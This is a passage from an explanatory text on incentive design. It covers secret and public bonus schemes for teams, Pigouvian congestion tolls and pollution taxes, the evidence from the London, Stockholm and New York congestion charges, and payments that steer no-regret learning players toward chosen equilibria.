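The workers must also be unable to compare contracts. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove to each other what the employer offered them, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reveals their contract, because colleagues assume the worst about anyone who doesn't. The employer then does no better than with public bonuses. This may help explain why some employers forbid staff to discuss pay, although they may also want to weaken workers' bargaining position.

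If the workers' costs differ, the employer should make the one with the lower cost more likely to go first. Suppose worker 1's cost of effort is still 1 but worker 2's is now 2.25. The best private scheme puts worker 1 first 80% of the time and pays bonuses of about 4.17 and 6.25. Once worker 2's cost reaches 4, the employer should always put worker 1 first, and secrecy no longer saves anything.

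In this model, a law making bonuses public would cause unequal pay. The employer would go back to paying 5 and 2.5, and the two workers together would gain at the employer's expense. But that conclusion assumes the employer can only announce bonuses and wait for the workers to act.

### A public choice between two contracts

In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026), worker 1 publicly chooses the contract before either worker starts work. If worker 1 chooses "collaborate", both workers get the same bonus for success. If the choice is "monopolise", worker 1 gets a much larger bonus and worker 2 gets nothing.

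In the earlier team, the equal bonus could be 2.6 and the monopoly bonus 5.15. Worker 2 shirks if worker 1 monopolises, since there is no reward for working. Worker 1's payoffs are:

| Worker 1's plan | If worker 2 works after "collaborate" | If worker 2 shirks after "collaborate" |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate and work | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Collaborate and shirk | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Monopolise and work | 1.06 | 1.06 |
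| Monopolise and shirk | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Worker 1 gets at most 1.04 by collaborating and then shirking, but gets 1.06 for certain by monopolising and working. A sensible worker 1 would therefore never collaborate intending to shirk. When worker 2 sees worker 1 choose to collaborate, worker 2 can conclude that worker 1 will work, and so works too. Worker 1 expects this and collaborates, because collaborating when both work gives worker 1 1.08, which is more than 1.06.

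The employer pays 4.16 on average, and can bring this as close to 4 as it likes by moving the equal bonus toward 2.5 and adjusting the monopoly bonus. Yuan proves that no scheme can reliably get everyone to work for less than 4. The scheme is also fair and transparent, because identical workers get the same bonus and everyone knows all the terms before starting work.

The outcome depends on how worker 2 interprets worker 1's choice. Formally, Yuan assumes that players discard weakly dominated strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. A less trusting worker 2 might treat "collaborate" as a mistake and shirk. If worker 1 expects that, monopolising is the better choice. This outcome is also an equilibrium, even under the usual requirement that players respond sensibly to every possible move, but only worker 1 works and the project succeeds 40% of the time.

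The incentives are also very weak when the bonus is close to the minimum. With a bonus of 2.6, only 0.02 separates each of worker 1's three best plans from the next. An equal bonus of 3 and a monopoly bonus of 5.75 would widen the gaps to 0.1 and raise average pay to 4.8, still less than the private scheme costs.

In larger teams, Yuan ranks the workers and lets everyone except the last choose whether to monopolise. If several do, only the highest-ranked of them gets the large bonus. The table shows what each scheme costs with two workers and with three. In the team of three, the chances of success are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 as the number of workers making an effort rises from none to three.

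| Scheme | Average pay, two workers | Average pay, three workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer sees effort and pays for it | 2 | 3 |
| Equal public bonuses, with joint shirking possible | 4 | 6 |
| Unequal public bonuses | 6 | 14 |
| Private bonuses with uncertain ranking | 5.33 | 10.29 |
| Public choice between contracts | 4 | 6 |

The unequal scheme quickly becomes expensive because the first of the three workers must be willing to work alone. Working alone raises the chance of success by only 0.1, so this worker needs a bonus of 10.

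Yuan's closest real example is the software company Buffer, which lets employees choose between about $10,000 more in salary and roughly 30% more equity, and publishes everyone's choice. About 75% had chosen the equity by February 2026. Choosing equity might signal a commitment to work hard, but it might equally reflect optimism about the company or less need for cash.

### What a designer must be able to infer

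The team's difficulties come from having only two possible results, success and failure, to represent four combinations of effort. In *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, Schwartzbach (2021) studies the general problem. A designer sees a signal whose probabilities depend on what the players did, and can pay or fine them according to it. Schwartzbach proves that the designer can create any desired payoffs only if the signals in effect reveal everything that happened.

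Each outcome of the game has a list of probabilities, one for each signal. The designer can create any payoffs if and only if no outcome's list is a weighted sum of the other outcomes' lists. This requires at least as many signals as outcomes.

The team fails this test in two ways. First, the chance of success is 0.4 whichever worker shirks alone, so the employer can't set different average payments for the two cases. Second, 0.4 is one-third of 0.8 plus two-thirds of 0.2. So whatever the employer pays for success and failure, a worker's average payment when one person works must be one-third of the average payment when both work plus two-thirds of the average payment when neither does. This example shows that lists can differ from one another and still fail the test, contrary to Schwartzbach's remark that it is enough for them to differ.

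A designer with a more modest aim can succeed with less information. The employer can't create every set of payoffs, but it can still get both workers to work. In another example from Schwartzbach, a seller offers an item online for $100. The item is worth $50 to the seller and more than $100 to the buyer. Without a payment scheme, the buyer would take the item and refuse to pay, so the seller wouldn't send it.

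Suppose that whenever the buyer refuses to pay, an arbitrator decides whether the seller sent the item, and is right 90% of the time. Both sides leave a deposit in advance. If the arbitrator decides the seller sent the item, the buyer loses $225 and the seller gets $6.25. If the arbitrator decides the seller didn't send it, the seller loses $56.25 and the buyer gets $25.

A buyer who cheats then loses $200 on average, and a seller who doesn't send the item loses $50. The small payments to the other side cancel out the average harm from the arbitrator's mistakes, so an honest party breaks even on average in a dispute. The seller now does best by sending the item and the buyer does best by paying. When they do, both get their deposits back.

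The deposits have to be larger when the arbitrator is less accurate. If the arbitrator were right only 60% of the time, the buyer would have to deposit $600. An arbitrator who was right half the time would be useless, however large the deposits.

Better information can let an employer pay smaller bonuses. Suppose an inspector reports on each worker separately and is right 90% of the time. A worker who makes an effort gets a good report with probability 0.9, and one who shirks gets it with probability 0.1. A bonus of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a good report is then enough to make effort worthwhile, whatever the other worker does. The employer pays the two workers 2.25 on average, instead of the 6 that unequal public bonuses would cost. It therefore saves money if the inspector costs less than 3.75 per project and the workers can't bribe the inspector.

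## Taxes and tolls that charge for harm to others

Each car on a busy road slows down the others, but drivers have no reason to count that delay when they choose a route. Economists call this an externality, an effect of one person's choice on other people that the person neither pays for nor gets paid for. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. The private cost of that unit then equals its cost to society, so people go ahead only if it is worth that much to them.

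### Two roads

Suppose many drivers travel between two towns every morning, by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes 0.3 hours if 30% do. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one. Every trip then takes 1 hour.

If only a share *x* take the narrow road, the average time is x² + (1 − x). This is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where half the drivers take half an hour and the rest take an hour, an average of 3/4. To get this split, the authority charges drivers for the delay they cause:

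> toll on a road = traffic on the road × extra travel time per extra unit of traffic

On the narrow road the toll is *x* × 1, or 1/2 at the best split. If every driver values an hour at 1, the narrow road costs *x* + 1/2 in time and money, and the wide road costs 1. These costs are equal when half the drivers take each road.

But every driver still bears a cost of 1. Drivers on the narrow road save half an hour but pay a toll worth exactly that much, and those on the wide road take as long as before. The only gain is the toll revenue, which comes to 1/4 per driver. If the authority shares it equally among the drivers, each one's cost falls to 3/4. If it wastes the money, they are no better off than without the toll.

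On a quiet day, the toll can leave drivers worse off without changing their routes. If only 40% of the usual drivers turn up, they all take the narrow road and arrive in 0.4 hours, which is already the best arrangement. As *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) points out, charging each driver for the delay they cause adds the equivalent of another 0.4 hours, which doubles their cost.

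### When the toll counts as a cost

Some authorities can't return toll money to drivers, and some charges take a form other than money, such as a deliberate delay. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, therefore look for tolls that minimise the sum of travel time and tolls paid, assuming that all drivers have the same start and destination.

One of their examples is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. Drivers can take a northern or a southern route, each with one wide and one narrow link that work like the two roads above. The narrow link comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Adding a shortcut that takes no time to drive between the routes' midpoints lets drivers use both narrow links and skip the wide ones. Everyone does so, and the trip takes 2 hours.

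| Tolls | Travel time | Toll paid | Total cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 on each narrow link, equal to the harm | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 on the shortcut | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A toll on the shortcut sends half the drivers along each of the other two routes, so nobody pays it, just as nobody collected the promised payments in the two-provider game. Pigou's tolls produce the same traffic, but every driver pays 0.5.

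Cole and colleagues prove that this disappointing result for Pigou's tolls holds in every network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic. In such networks, the best tolls can't cut the total cost by more than a quarter, and closing roads works just as well. When travel times rise in more complicated ways, tolls can do far better than closures. Unless P equals NP, no fast method for setting tolls can guarantee a total cost less than a third above the minimum. In straight-line networks, charging no tolls already keeps the total cost within a third of the minimum.

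### Drivers who value time differently

In an earlier paper, *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (2003), the same three researchers model drivers who differ in how much they would pay to save time. The usual extension of Pigou's rule would then charge different drivers different amounts for the same road. They prove that charging every driver the same toll on a given road can still minimise total travel time if all drivers share a start and destination and care at least a little about money.

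On the two roads, the toll has to deter exactly half the drivers. Suppose the value they put on an hour ranges evenly from $10 to $50. With traffic split equally, the narrow road saves half an hour. That is worth $15 to the median driver, who values an hour at $30, so the toll should be $15. Some drivers gain even if the authority wastes the revenue. Someone who values an hour at $50, for example, pays $15 to save time worth $25. Drivers on the wide road are no worse off. If the wide road also slowed down as people moved to it, the drivers there would be worse off, and they are the ones who value time least, often because they earn less.

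Minimising the hours drivers spend travelling does not quite minimise the total value of those hours. The drivers who stay on the narrow road value an hour at $40 on average, so one more car among them does $20 of harm rather than $15. A toll equal to the harm would settle at about $18, with 44% of drivers on the narrow road. According to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), later researchers found that charging for marginal harm can also create perverse incentives when drivers differ in how strongly they respond to tolls.

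### Taxes and subsidies

Paying drivers 1/2 to take the wide road would split the traffic just as a charge of 1/2 on the narrow one does. But the authority would spend 1/4 per driver instead of collecting it, and the time a driver spends on either road, minus any subsidy, would come to only 1/2. Someone who values the trip at 0.7 would stay at home under the toll but travel under the subsidy, even though the trip uses up an hour. A refund that goes only to people who travel also encourages such trips, to a lesser extent, so the authority should pay it to everyone, including those who stay at home.

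Subsidies can attract new polluters as well as new drivers. Suppose a factory emits 2 tonnes of a pollutant, each tonne causes harm worth 6, and the factory can avoid one tonne at a cost of 4. Under a tax of 6 per tonne, it avoids that tonne and pays tax on the other, so its profit falls by 10. If it earned 5 before the tax, it closes. It should close, because even after the cut it would earn only 1 before tax while causing harm worth 6.

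If the government instead pays 6 for each tonne avoided, every factory makes the same cut but gains 2. The factory that earned 5 now earns 7, and one that would have lost 1 now opens. If the number of factories more than doubles, total pollution rises even though each one emits half as much. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates pointed out this effect. Paying factories to close as well would remove it, but the government would then have to work out which factories would really have opened.

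### A price or a limit

A government can also limit total pollution and let firms trade permits to pollute. If it knew everyone's costs, it could get the same result from a limit or a price. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government must decide before it knows how much cutting pollution will cost.

Suppose the *q*th unit of pollution costs *q* to remove on average, with equal chances of costing 3 more or 3 less. The benefit of removing that unit is 15 − *q*/2 in one case and 30 − 2*q* in another. In both cases the government's best guess is a cut of 10 units, which it can require or encourage with a tax of 10 per unit.

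| | Best cut if costs are high or low | Cut under the tax | Cut under the limit | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit falls slowly | 8 or 12 | 7 or 13 | 10 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Benefit falls steeply | 9 or 11 | 7 or 13 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |

Firms that face a tax cut less when cutting is expensive, which is right in direction but may go too far. A limit doesn't respond to costs at all. If the cost of removing another unit rises by *c* with each unit, the benefit falls by *b*, and σ² is the variance of the cost, Weitzman's result is:

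> advantage of the price over the limit = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

The government should prefer a price to a limit if the marginal cost of cutting pollution rises faster than the marginal benefit falls, and a limit if it rises more slowly. A limit is better for a poison that is harmless up to some level and deadly above it. Many economists prefer to price carbon dioxide because it builds up over decades, so one year's emissions hardly affect how much harm the next tonne does. Uncertainty about the benefits affects the choice only if the benefits tend to move with the costs.

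### A toll that follows the traffic

To set the right fixed toll, the authority has to predict how many people will use the road once the toll is in place, which requires knowing their preferences. William Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, proposed a toll equal to the harm at the current level of traffic. On the narrow road, the toll would be *x* at every moment. The authority then has to know how traffic affects delay and what the delay costs, but not why people travel or which road they prefer.

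Suppose drivers enjoy the scenery on the wide road enough to offset 0.2 of the hour, and the authority doesn't know this. The best share on the narrow road is now 40%, but a fixed toll of 1/2 would leave only 30% there. Under Sandholm's scheme, the narrow road takes *x* hours and has a toll of *x*, while the wide road is equivalent to 0.8 hours. Drivers therefore settle where 2*x* = 0.8, with 40% on the narrow road and a toll of 0.4.

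Drivers don't have to foresee this. When the price includes the harm, any driver who switches to a cheaper option also lowers the total cost across all drivers. As long as people move gradually towards better options, the total keeps falling until they reach the best split. If they all reacted at once, the narrow road could alternate between full and empty. The scheme can also get stuck when people benefit from one another's choices, as the telephone buyers did, because there may be several outcomes that no small change improves. The VCG payment also charges people for the loss they cause others, but it requires them to report their preferences.

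### Coase's objection

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that Pigou's approach leaves out what the people harmed could do to avoid the damage. His example is a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. If the government taxes the smoke at $100, the factory installs a device that costs $90 to prevent it. But if the neighbours could avoid the damage by moving for $40, that would cost $50 less than the device.

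Coase also argued that if bargaining were free and the law clear about who has which rights, the parties would find the cheaper solution themselves, and the law would determine only who paid for it. If the factory had the right to smoke, the neighbours would move at their own expense. If the neighbours had a right to clean air, the factory would pay them between $40 and $90 to move, and would keep smoking.

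A partial reply to Coase is that the tax should equal the damage that actually occurs. If the neighbours leave, there is no damage and no tax, and since they don't receive the revenue, they have a reason to leave when moving is cheaper than staying. But if the factory has already installed its device, the neighbours have no reason to move, and as long as they stay, the factory has no reason to remove it. The neighbours leaving and the factory keeping its device are therefore both equilibria, and the tax doesn't determine which one the parties reach.

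The more practical reply is that bargaining is rarely free, as Coase himself stressed. The drivers who make the 274,000 private car trips into central Manhattan on an average day can't negotiate with one another. Even if somebody organised a fund to pay drivers to stay away, each contributor would rather let the others pay. Even two parties can fail to agree if each hides what a deal is worth to them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under general conditions, no bargaining procedure can entirely avoid this problem without outside money.

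### Stockholm and London

Stockholm tested a congestion charge from January to July 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth compared with a year earlier. Most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended, and traffic fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. This pattern is hard to explain by anything but the charge. The city had also added bus services several months before the trial, but these had little visible effect on car traffic by themselves.

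The trial changed opinions too. Only about a third of residents supported the charge shortly before it began, but in a referendum in September 2006, about 53% of the yes and no votes in the city were in favour. Several surrounding towns held their own votes, and most voters there opposed it. Support in the city grew to about two-thirds after the charge became permanent.

London has charged drivers to enter its centre since February 2003. The charge was £5 a day at first and has been £18 since January 2026. In the first year, 18% fewer vehicles with four or more wheels entered during charging hours than in 2002, and delays fell by about 30%. By 2008, delays were back to roughly their 2002 level, although traffic was still well below it. The transport authority blamed roadworks and the space it had given to buses and pedestrians. Comparing 2008 with 2002 can't show whether the charge had stopped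 reducing delays or was still keeping them from being worse.

### New York's first two years

On 5 January 2025 New York became the first American city to charge vehicles for entering its centre. Most car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 overnight. Truck drivers pay more, and passengers pay 75 cents per taxi trip or $1.50 per Uber or Lyft trip. Drivers who stay on the highways along the two rivers pay nothing.

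The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and spends the proceeds on public transport, published its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) after a year. It estimated how many vehicles would have come without the toll by adjusting October counts from 2022 and 2023 for the season, using bridge and tunnel traffic. It also compared speeds in 2025 with those in 2024. In the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a research group, made the same speed comparison using taxi records.

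Researchers have also used places outside the toll zone to estimate what would have happened without the toll. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data on speeds in Philadelphia, Chicago, Boston, Atlanta and Baltimore to build a synthetic control, an estimate of how New York's speeds would otherwise have changed. Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, compared streets inside the zone with Manhattan streets north of it.

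| Measure | Source | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering, January–October 2025 | MTA | Adjusted counts from 2022 and 2023 | −11% |
| Distance driven in the zone, January–September 2025 | MTA | 2024 | −7.1% |
| Peak speed in the zone and on its highways | MTA | 2024 | +4.6% |
| Speed of taxi and app-based trips within the zone | Transportation Research Board | 2024 | +1% |
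| Speed in the zone | Cook and colleagues | Five other cities | +11% |
| Traffic on streets in the zone | Prajapati | Streets north of 60th Street | −40% to −45% |

The last figure is probably far too high. If it and the MTA's estimate of distance driven were both right, traffic on the streets north of the zone would have grown by more than half. Those streets are a poor comparison because the toll affects them too, for instance when drivers change their route to avoid it. The MTA's estimate of distance is also imprecise, since it averages two models that put the fall at 3.7% and 10.5%.

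The speed estimates differ partly because they cover different roads and vehicles. A comparison with 2024 also attributes every other change between the two years to the toll, so it understates the benefit if traffic would otherwise have slowed down. The synthetic control is meant to correct for this. Even an 11% increase is only about 1 mile per hour in a zone where traffic averaged 8 or 9. Speeds rose more on the way in. According to the MTA, morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by an average of 23%, and in the Holland Tunnel from 10.8 to 16.2 miles per hour.

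Drivers also shifted their trips to avoid the higher rate. Weekday entries fell sharply after 5 a.m., when the peak charge begins, but rose in the hour before. The MTA found this pattern only among passenger cars, not among trucks or taxis.

Evidence on other benefits is mixed. Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, spending or the number of visitors. The MTA announced a 22% fall in pollution in the zone in its anniversary statement, *ICYMI* (2026), but its evaluation report found no significant change in the main pollutants around the region. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (2026), Chikish, Colman and colleagues found that ambulances travelled 5% to 6% faster. They compared trips near the 60th Street boundary because the fire department had also begun sending patients to the nearest hospital, which would have distorted a wider comparison.

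By November 2026 the MTA estimated that traffic had fallen by 15%, as Nessen (2026) reported in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*. That figure is harder to assess because the MTA stopped updating its comparison with the earlier counts after the first year.

### Who pays and who gains

In draft slides for *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues estimate what the toll is worth to people in private cars. They value an hour of time at $40 and don't count how the city uses the revenue.

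| Per day | Trips that pay the toll | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Average time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Gain to drivers | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

As on the two roads, the drivers who pay the toll don't save enough time to make up for it. On their average trip, the time saved is worth the toll only to someone who values an hour at $169 or more. But here, unlike on the two roads, drivers as a group gain even before the city spends any of the money, because fewer cars heading for Manhattan also means less traffic on untolled roads across the region.

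These figures allow a rough check on whether the $9 toll matches the harm. The MTA estimates that about 72,000 fewer vehicles a day entered the zone and its highways. Dividing the hours saved by that number gives 1.4 hours, or $57, for each vehicle that stayed away. This is an average based on estimates from different periods, but it suggests that a driver who enters at $9 pays for only a small part of the delay. The right toll may still be lower than $57, because the harm from each extra car falls as roads clear, and a high charge on one area pushes some drivers onto free roads that are also congested.

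The toll also fits Pigou's rule badly because it charges for entering the zone, not for driving within it, so a car pays the same for crossing one block as for circling all day. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) object that the scheme is much harder on private drivers than on people who use taxis, ride-hailing or delivery services, although private cars make up a minority of the zone's traffic. They consider this difference unfair and one reason the toll does relatively little to reduce congestion there.

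Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst, proposes charging taxis 15 cents a minute and app-based cars 30 cents a minute, in place of all their current surcharges. His model predicts that this would raise the same amount of money and increase the toll's effect on speeds in the zone from 4.3% to 6.4%, compared with 5.8% from raising the car toll to $12.

Less is known about how the costs fall on rich and poor. The Public Policy Institute (2025), summarising the first version of the study by Cook and colleagues, reports that speeds on roads in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods rose at least as much as elsewhere. This finding doesn't show who pays the toll or who uses the trains it funds. The MTA collected $578 million in 2025, and the law requires the toll to support $15 billion of investment in public transport. Spending the revenue on better trains helps people who had already given up driving,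 but does less for drivers with no practical alternative.

Politicians nearly stopped the toll twice. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suspended it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15, then brought it back at $9. In February 2025 the Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval. A federal judge, Lewis Liman, ruled against the administration in March 2026. It appealed in June, arguing among other things that an agency may change its mind about an approval, as Colon (2026) describes in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*.

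At the end of November 2026 that appeal was still pending and the toll remained in force. By then the MTA had successfully defended the toll in nine lawsuits (Meyer and Colon, 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*). The same appeals court has rejected a claim by two suburban counties that the toll restricts the right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). The federal transport department announced $100 million in grants for reducing congestion and listed road pricing among the eligible projects, then removed that mention from its website. New York plans to raise its toll to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, though Schmidt warns that politics could interfere.

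## Steering players who learn, when payoffs are unknown

Most designers in the earlier sections relied on players to work out the best choice before making it. Many players, such as commuters who try different routes or programs that bid in online auctions, learn from experience instead. A designer can pay them while they learn and infer their payoffs from how they react. But the designer then also has to pay for some of their mistakes.

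### Regret

A player's regret is what they would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round, minus what they actually earned. Suppose customer 2 in the two-provider game chose the fast provider in seven of ten rounds and the slow one in the other three. Customer 1 would have earned 7 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 39 by always choosing fast, and 34 by always choosing slow. If customer 1 earned 35, their regret is 4, or 0.4 per round.

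A no-regret learner is a player whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do. One simple way to achieve this is to choose at random, giving more weight to options that would have earned more so far. The total regret of such methods typically grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds brings only ten times as much regret.

No-regret learners don't need to know the game or predict what others will do, but a designer can still rely on them to drop an option that is always worse. If one choice is better than the rest by at least 0.1 in every round, each wrong choice adds at least 0.1 to the player's regret. A player whose total regret is at most 100 can therefore make at most 1,000 wrong choices, however long the game lasts.

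### Why a fixed budget fails

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a designer can move players from one equilibrium to another. The designer knows the game and a limit on the players' regret, and can pay players but not fine them. The designer succeeds if play approaches the target equilibrium as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the average payment per round falls towards zero.

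Suppose two offices exchange files every day, using either old or new software. Each gains 0.5 if both use the old software, 1 if both use the new, and nothing if they differ. Both currently use the old software.

No fixed total budget can guarantee that the offices switch. Suppose the designer has 100 to spend. On any day when keeping the old software is still an equilibrium under the designer's offers, the offices can keep it. To break that equilibrium, the designer must offer one office more than 0.5 for switching alone. That office can then switch alone, collect the payment and go back to the old software the next day. The designer can afford this fewer than 200 times.

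These offices still count as no-regret learners because they have no regret on days when they play an equilibrium, and the few other days add only a limited amount. In the proof, they wait 10,000 days before they start behaving this way, so that their regret never exceeds the permitted 2√T. Few real offices would be so stubborn, and many learning methods would settle on the new software after a short push. The proof shows only that the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee that offices will settle on it.

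### A small bonus and a guarantee

The designer can succeed if its total budget grows with T, even if it grows more slowly than T. In a game where everyone makes one choice per round and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues use this rule:

> payment for the target choice = α if everyone else makes theirs, and α + 1 if anyone doesn't

The extra 1 is a guarantee, like the free promises in the two-provider game, that covers any loss another player's choice could cause. The small bonus α makes the target choice strictly better than the others, which matters because learners might never settle on a choice that only ties for best. With a bonus of 0.1, an office that chooses the new software gets 1.1 whatever the other office does, while the old software gives it at most 0.5.

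Players who reason perfectly would never claim on the guarantee, but learners will, because they make mistakes. A larger bonus reduces the mistakes but costs more itself. If two players each have an average regret of *r* per round, then:

> share of wrong choices by each player ≤ r/α
> average payment to each player ≤ α + r/α

The limit on payments is lowest when α = √r. If *r* is 1/√T, the best bonus is T^(−1/4), and mistakes and payments shrink at the same rate:

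| Rounds | Bonus | Wrong choices, at most | Average payment to each player, at most | Total paid to each player, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 63,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2 million |

Convergence is slow, taking 10,000 times as many rounds to cut the limits by a factor of ten. But these limits allow for targets where a player is indifferent between two choices. In the two-provider game, each customer strictly prefers their own side of the split. The earlier promises of 10 make the intended choices better by at least 1 without any bonus, so mistakes and payments both shrink like 1/√T.

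### When the designer sees only what happened

In a game with several moves, a strategy also covers what a player would have done in situations that never arose. If the players are programs, a designer may be able to see their complete strategies. The designer can then adjust each player's payoff to what it would have been if everyone else had followed the target, and add a bonus for following the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the target and the average payment again shrink like T^(−1/4), and that no payment needs to exceed 3.

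If the designer sees only the moves players actually made, it can pay everyone a small bonus when all have followed the target. When somebody has visibly departed from it, the designer makes a large payment to those who haven't. The distance from the target still shrinks like T^(−1/4), but the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8), and the large payment grows like T^(1/8). Ignoring constants that depend on the game, after 100 million rounds the distance is 0.01, the average payment is 0.1 and the large payment is 10.

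An example with 100 hunters shows why no fixed limit on payments works in every game. Each day there are 101 equally likely cases. In 100 of them, a different hunter goes out alone, and in the other, all the hunters go out together. When their turn comes, hunters can't tell whether they are alone. A lone hunter gets 0.5 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In a joint hunt, they take turns, starting with a random hunter. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but the first to choose hare ends the hunt and everyone gets nothing.

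If they all choose hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 0.5 on days alone and gains nothing. The designer could pay for stag on those days, but it would have to keep paying after everybody had switched. To avoid that, it can pay only when a hunter opens a joint hunt with stag and the next hunter chooses hare. The chance to earn this payment comes up only a hundredth as often as a day alone, so the payment has to be more than 50, although no hunter can gain more than 1 from hunting. With more hunters, the payment would have to be even larger. The argument uses ever larger games, so it doesn't show that the limit on payments must rise over time within any one game.

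Simulations suggest that smaller payments than the proof requires often suffice. Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on three-card Kuhn poker and other standard games, with players who used a common learning method for poker. Because the values in the proof were too extreme to be practical, they kept the large payment fixed and adjusted the bonus during play. In most of the games, a large payment of 8 or less brought the players to the exact target. In a small stag hunt, players from three of four starting points settled on the worse equilibrium without payments, but fading payments steered them to the better one.

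### Random targets need advice

Payments alone can't always steer players to an equilibrium in which they choose at random. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, two radio operators each choose channel A or B. Each gains 1 if they choose the same channel and loses 1 if they don't, but a neighbour loses 10 whenever they match. In the best equilibrium for the three of them, each operator chooses at random with equal odds.

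The operators could instead play an equilibrium without randomness, if the designer's payments leave one. If they match, the neighbour suffers. Differing is an equilibrium only if the designer pays each operator at least 2. The designer can remove all the equilibria without randomness only by offering more than 2 in both of the outcomes where the operators differ. The designer therefore cannot end the neighbour's suffering without continuing to pay.

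The designer can solve this with private recommendations drawn at random, as in the two-provider game. Following the recommendation is then a single strategy that the designer can reward like any other. The rates above still apply, with larger constants.

### Why some payments can never fade

So far the target has been an equilibrium of the original game, with or without advice. Mutual cooperation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma isn't an equilibrium, because each player could gain 2 by defecting. If the designer pays a cooperating player only 1.5, that player would have earned 0.5 more per round by always defecting. The player's regret then grows in proportion to T, which can't happen with no-regret learners. The designer must therefore keep paying each player about 2, or 4 in total, in every round. This is the price of the outcome in Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, and payments can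 shrink toward zero only where that price is zero.

A designer who can give players better information may still have to pay them. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, study two investors who don't know whether times are good or bad. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and an investor gains 1 by investing alone. If both invest, each gains 2 in good times and loses 4 in bad times. A designer who wants both to invest every time can send them signals about the times. But if both always invest, each loses 1 per round on average, whatever the signals. They would do better by never investing, so the designer has to pay each of them at least 1 per round on average.

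The scheme that Yorulmaz and colleagues propose pays more than 4 in this example, enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad times. If the investors couldn't tell good times from bad, just over 1 would be enough. Signals before the first round can still help by giving players a better start. If they raise a player's chance of starting with the right one of two actions from 50% to 90%, the 95%-confidence limit on wrong choices falls by about 28%.

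### Learning preferences from reactions to payments

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell which outcomes are equilibria or how large a guarantee must be. In 2008, Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes addressed this problem with a method called policy teaching. The designer pays one agent to make a series of decisions differently, without knowing the agent's preferences. The designer picks a set of preferences that fits the agent's past behaviour and offers rewards that would work if the agent had those preferences. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, the designer rules out that set and tries another. Finding the best rewards is NP-hard even when the preferences are known. In simulations, the method usually needed only a few attempts. It assumes that the agent responds to each offer with the plan that is best for it.

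A learner's preferences are harder to infer from its choices because those choices also depend on past offers. A city could measure how much an ordinary commuter prefers the train by raising a bus subsidy until the commuter switches. A learning program with the same preference might not switch at that subsidy. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the program has earned 100 more than either fixed choice would have, it could choose badly for the next hundred rounds and still have no regret.

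Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* by continually adjusting the payments. The designer lowers the payment for options the player chooses often and raises it for those the player neglects. Over time, the average payments offset the player's preferences. If a train trip is worth 0.3 more to the player than a bus trip, the bus payment eventually averages about 0.3 more than the train payment. With several players, the designer uses private signals to study them one at a time.

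This method reveals only how a player compares their own options, which is all the designer needs to steer them. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. The designer then chooses a target by weighing its value against the payments it needs. If mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 7 per round to the designer and other outcomes are worth nothing, the designer should keep paying 4 per round, for a net gain of 3. A designer who starts without knowing the payoffs can get within about T^(−1/4) of the best possible average gain over T rounds.

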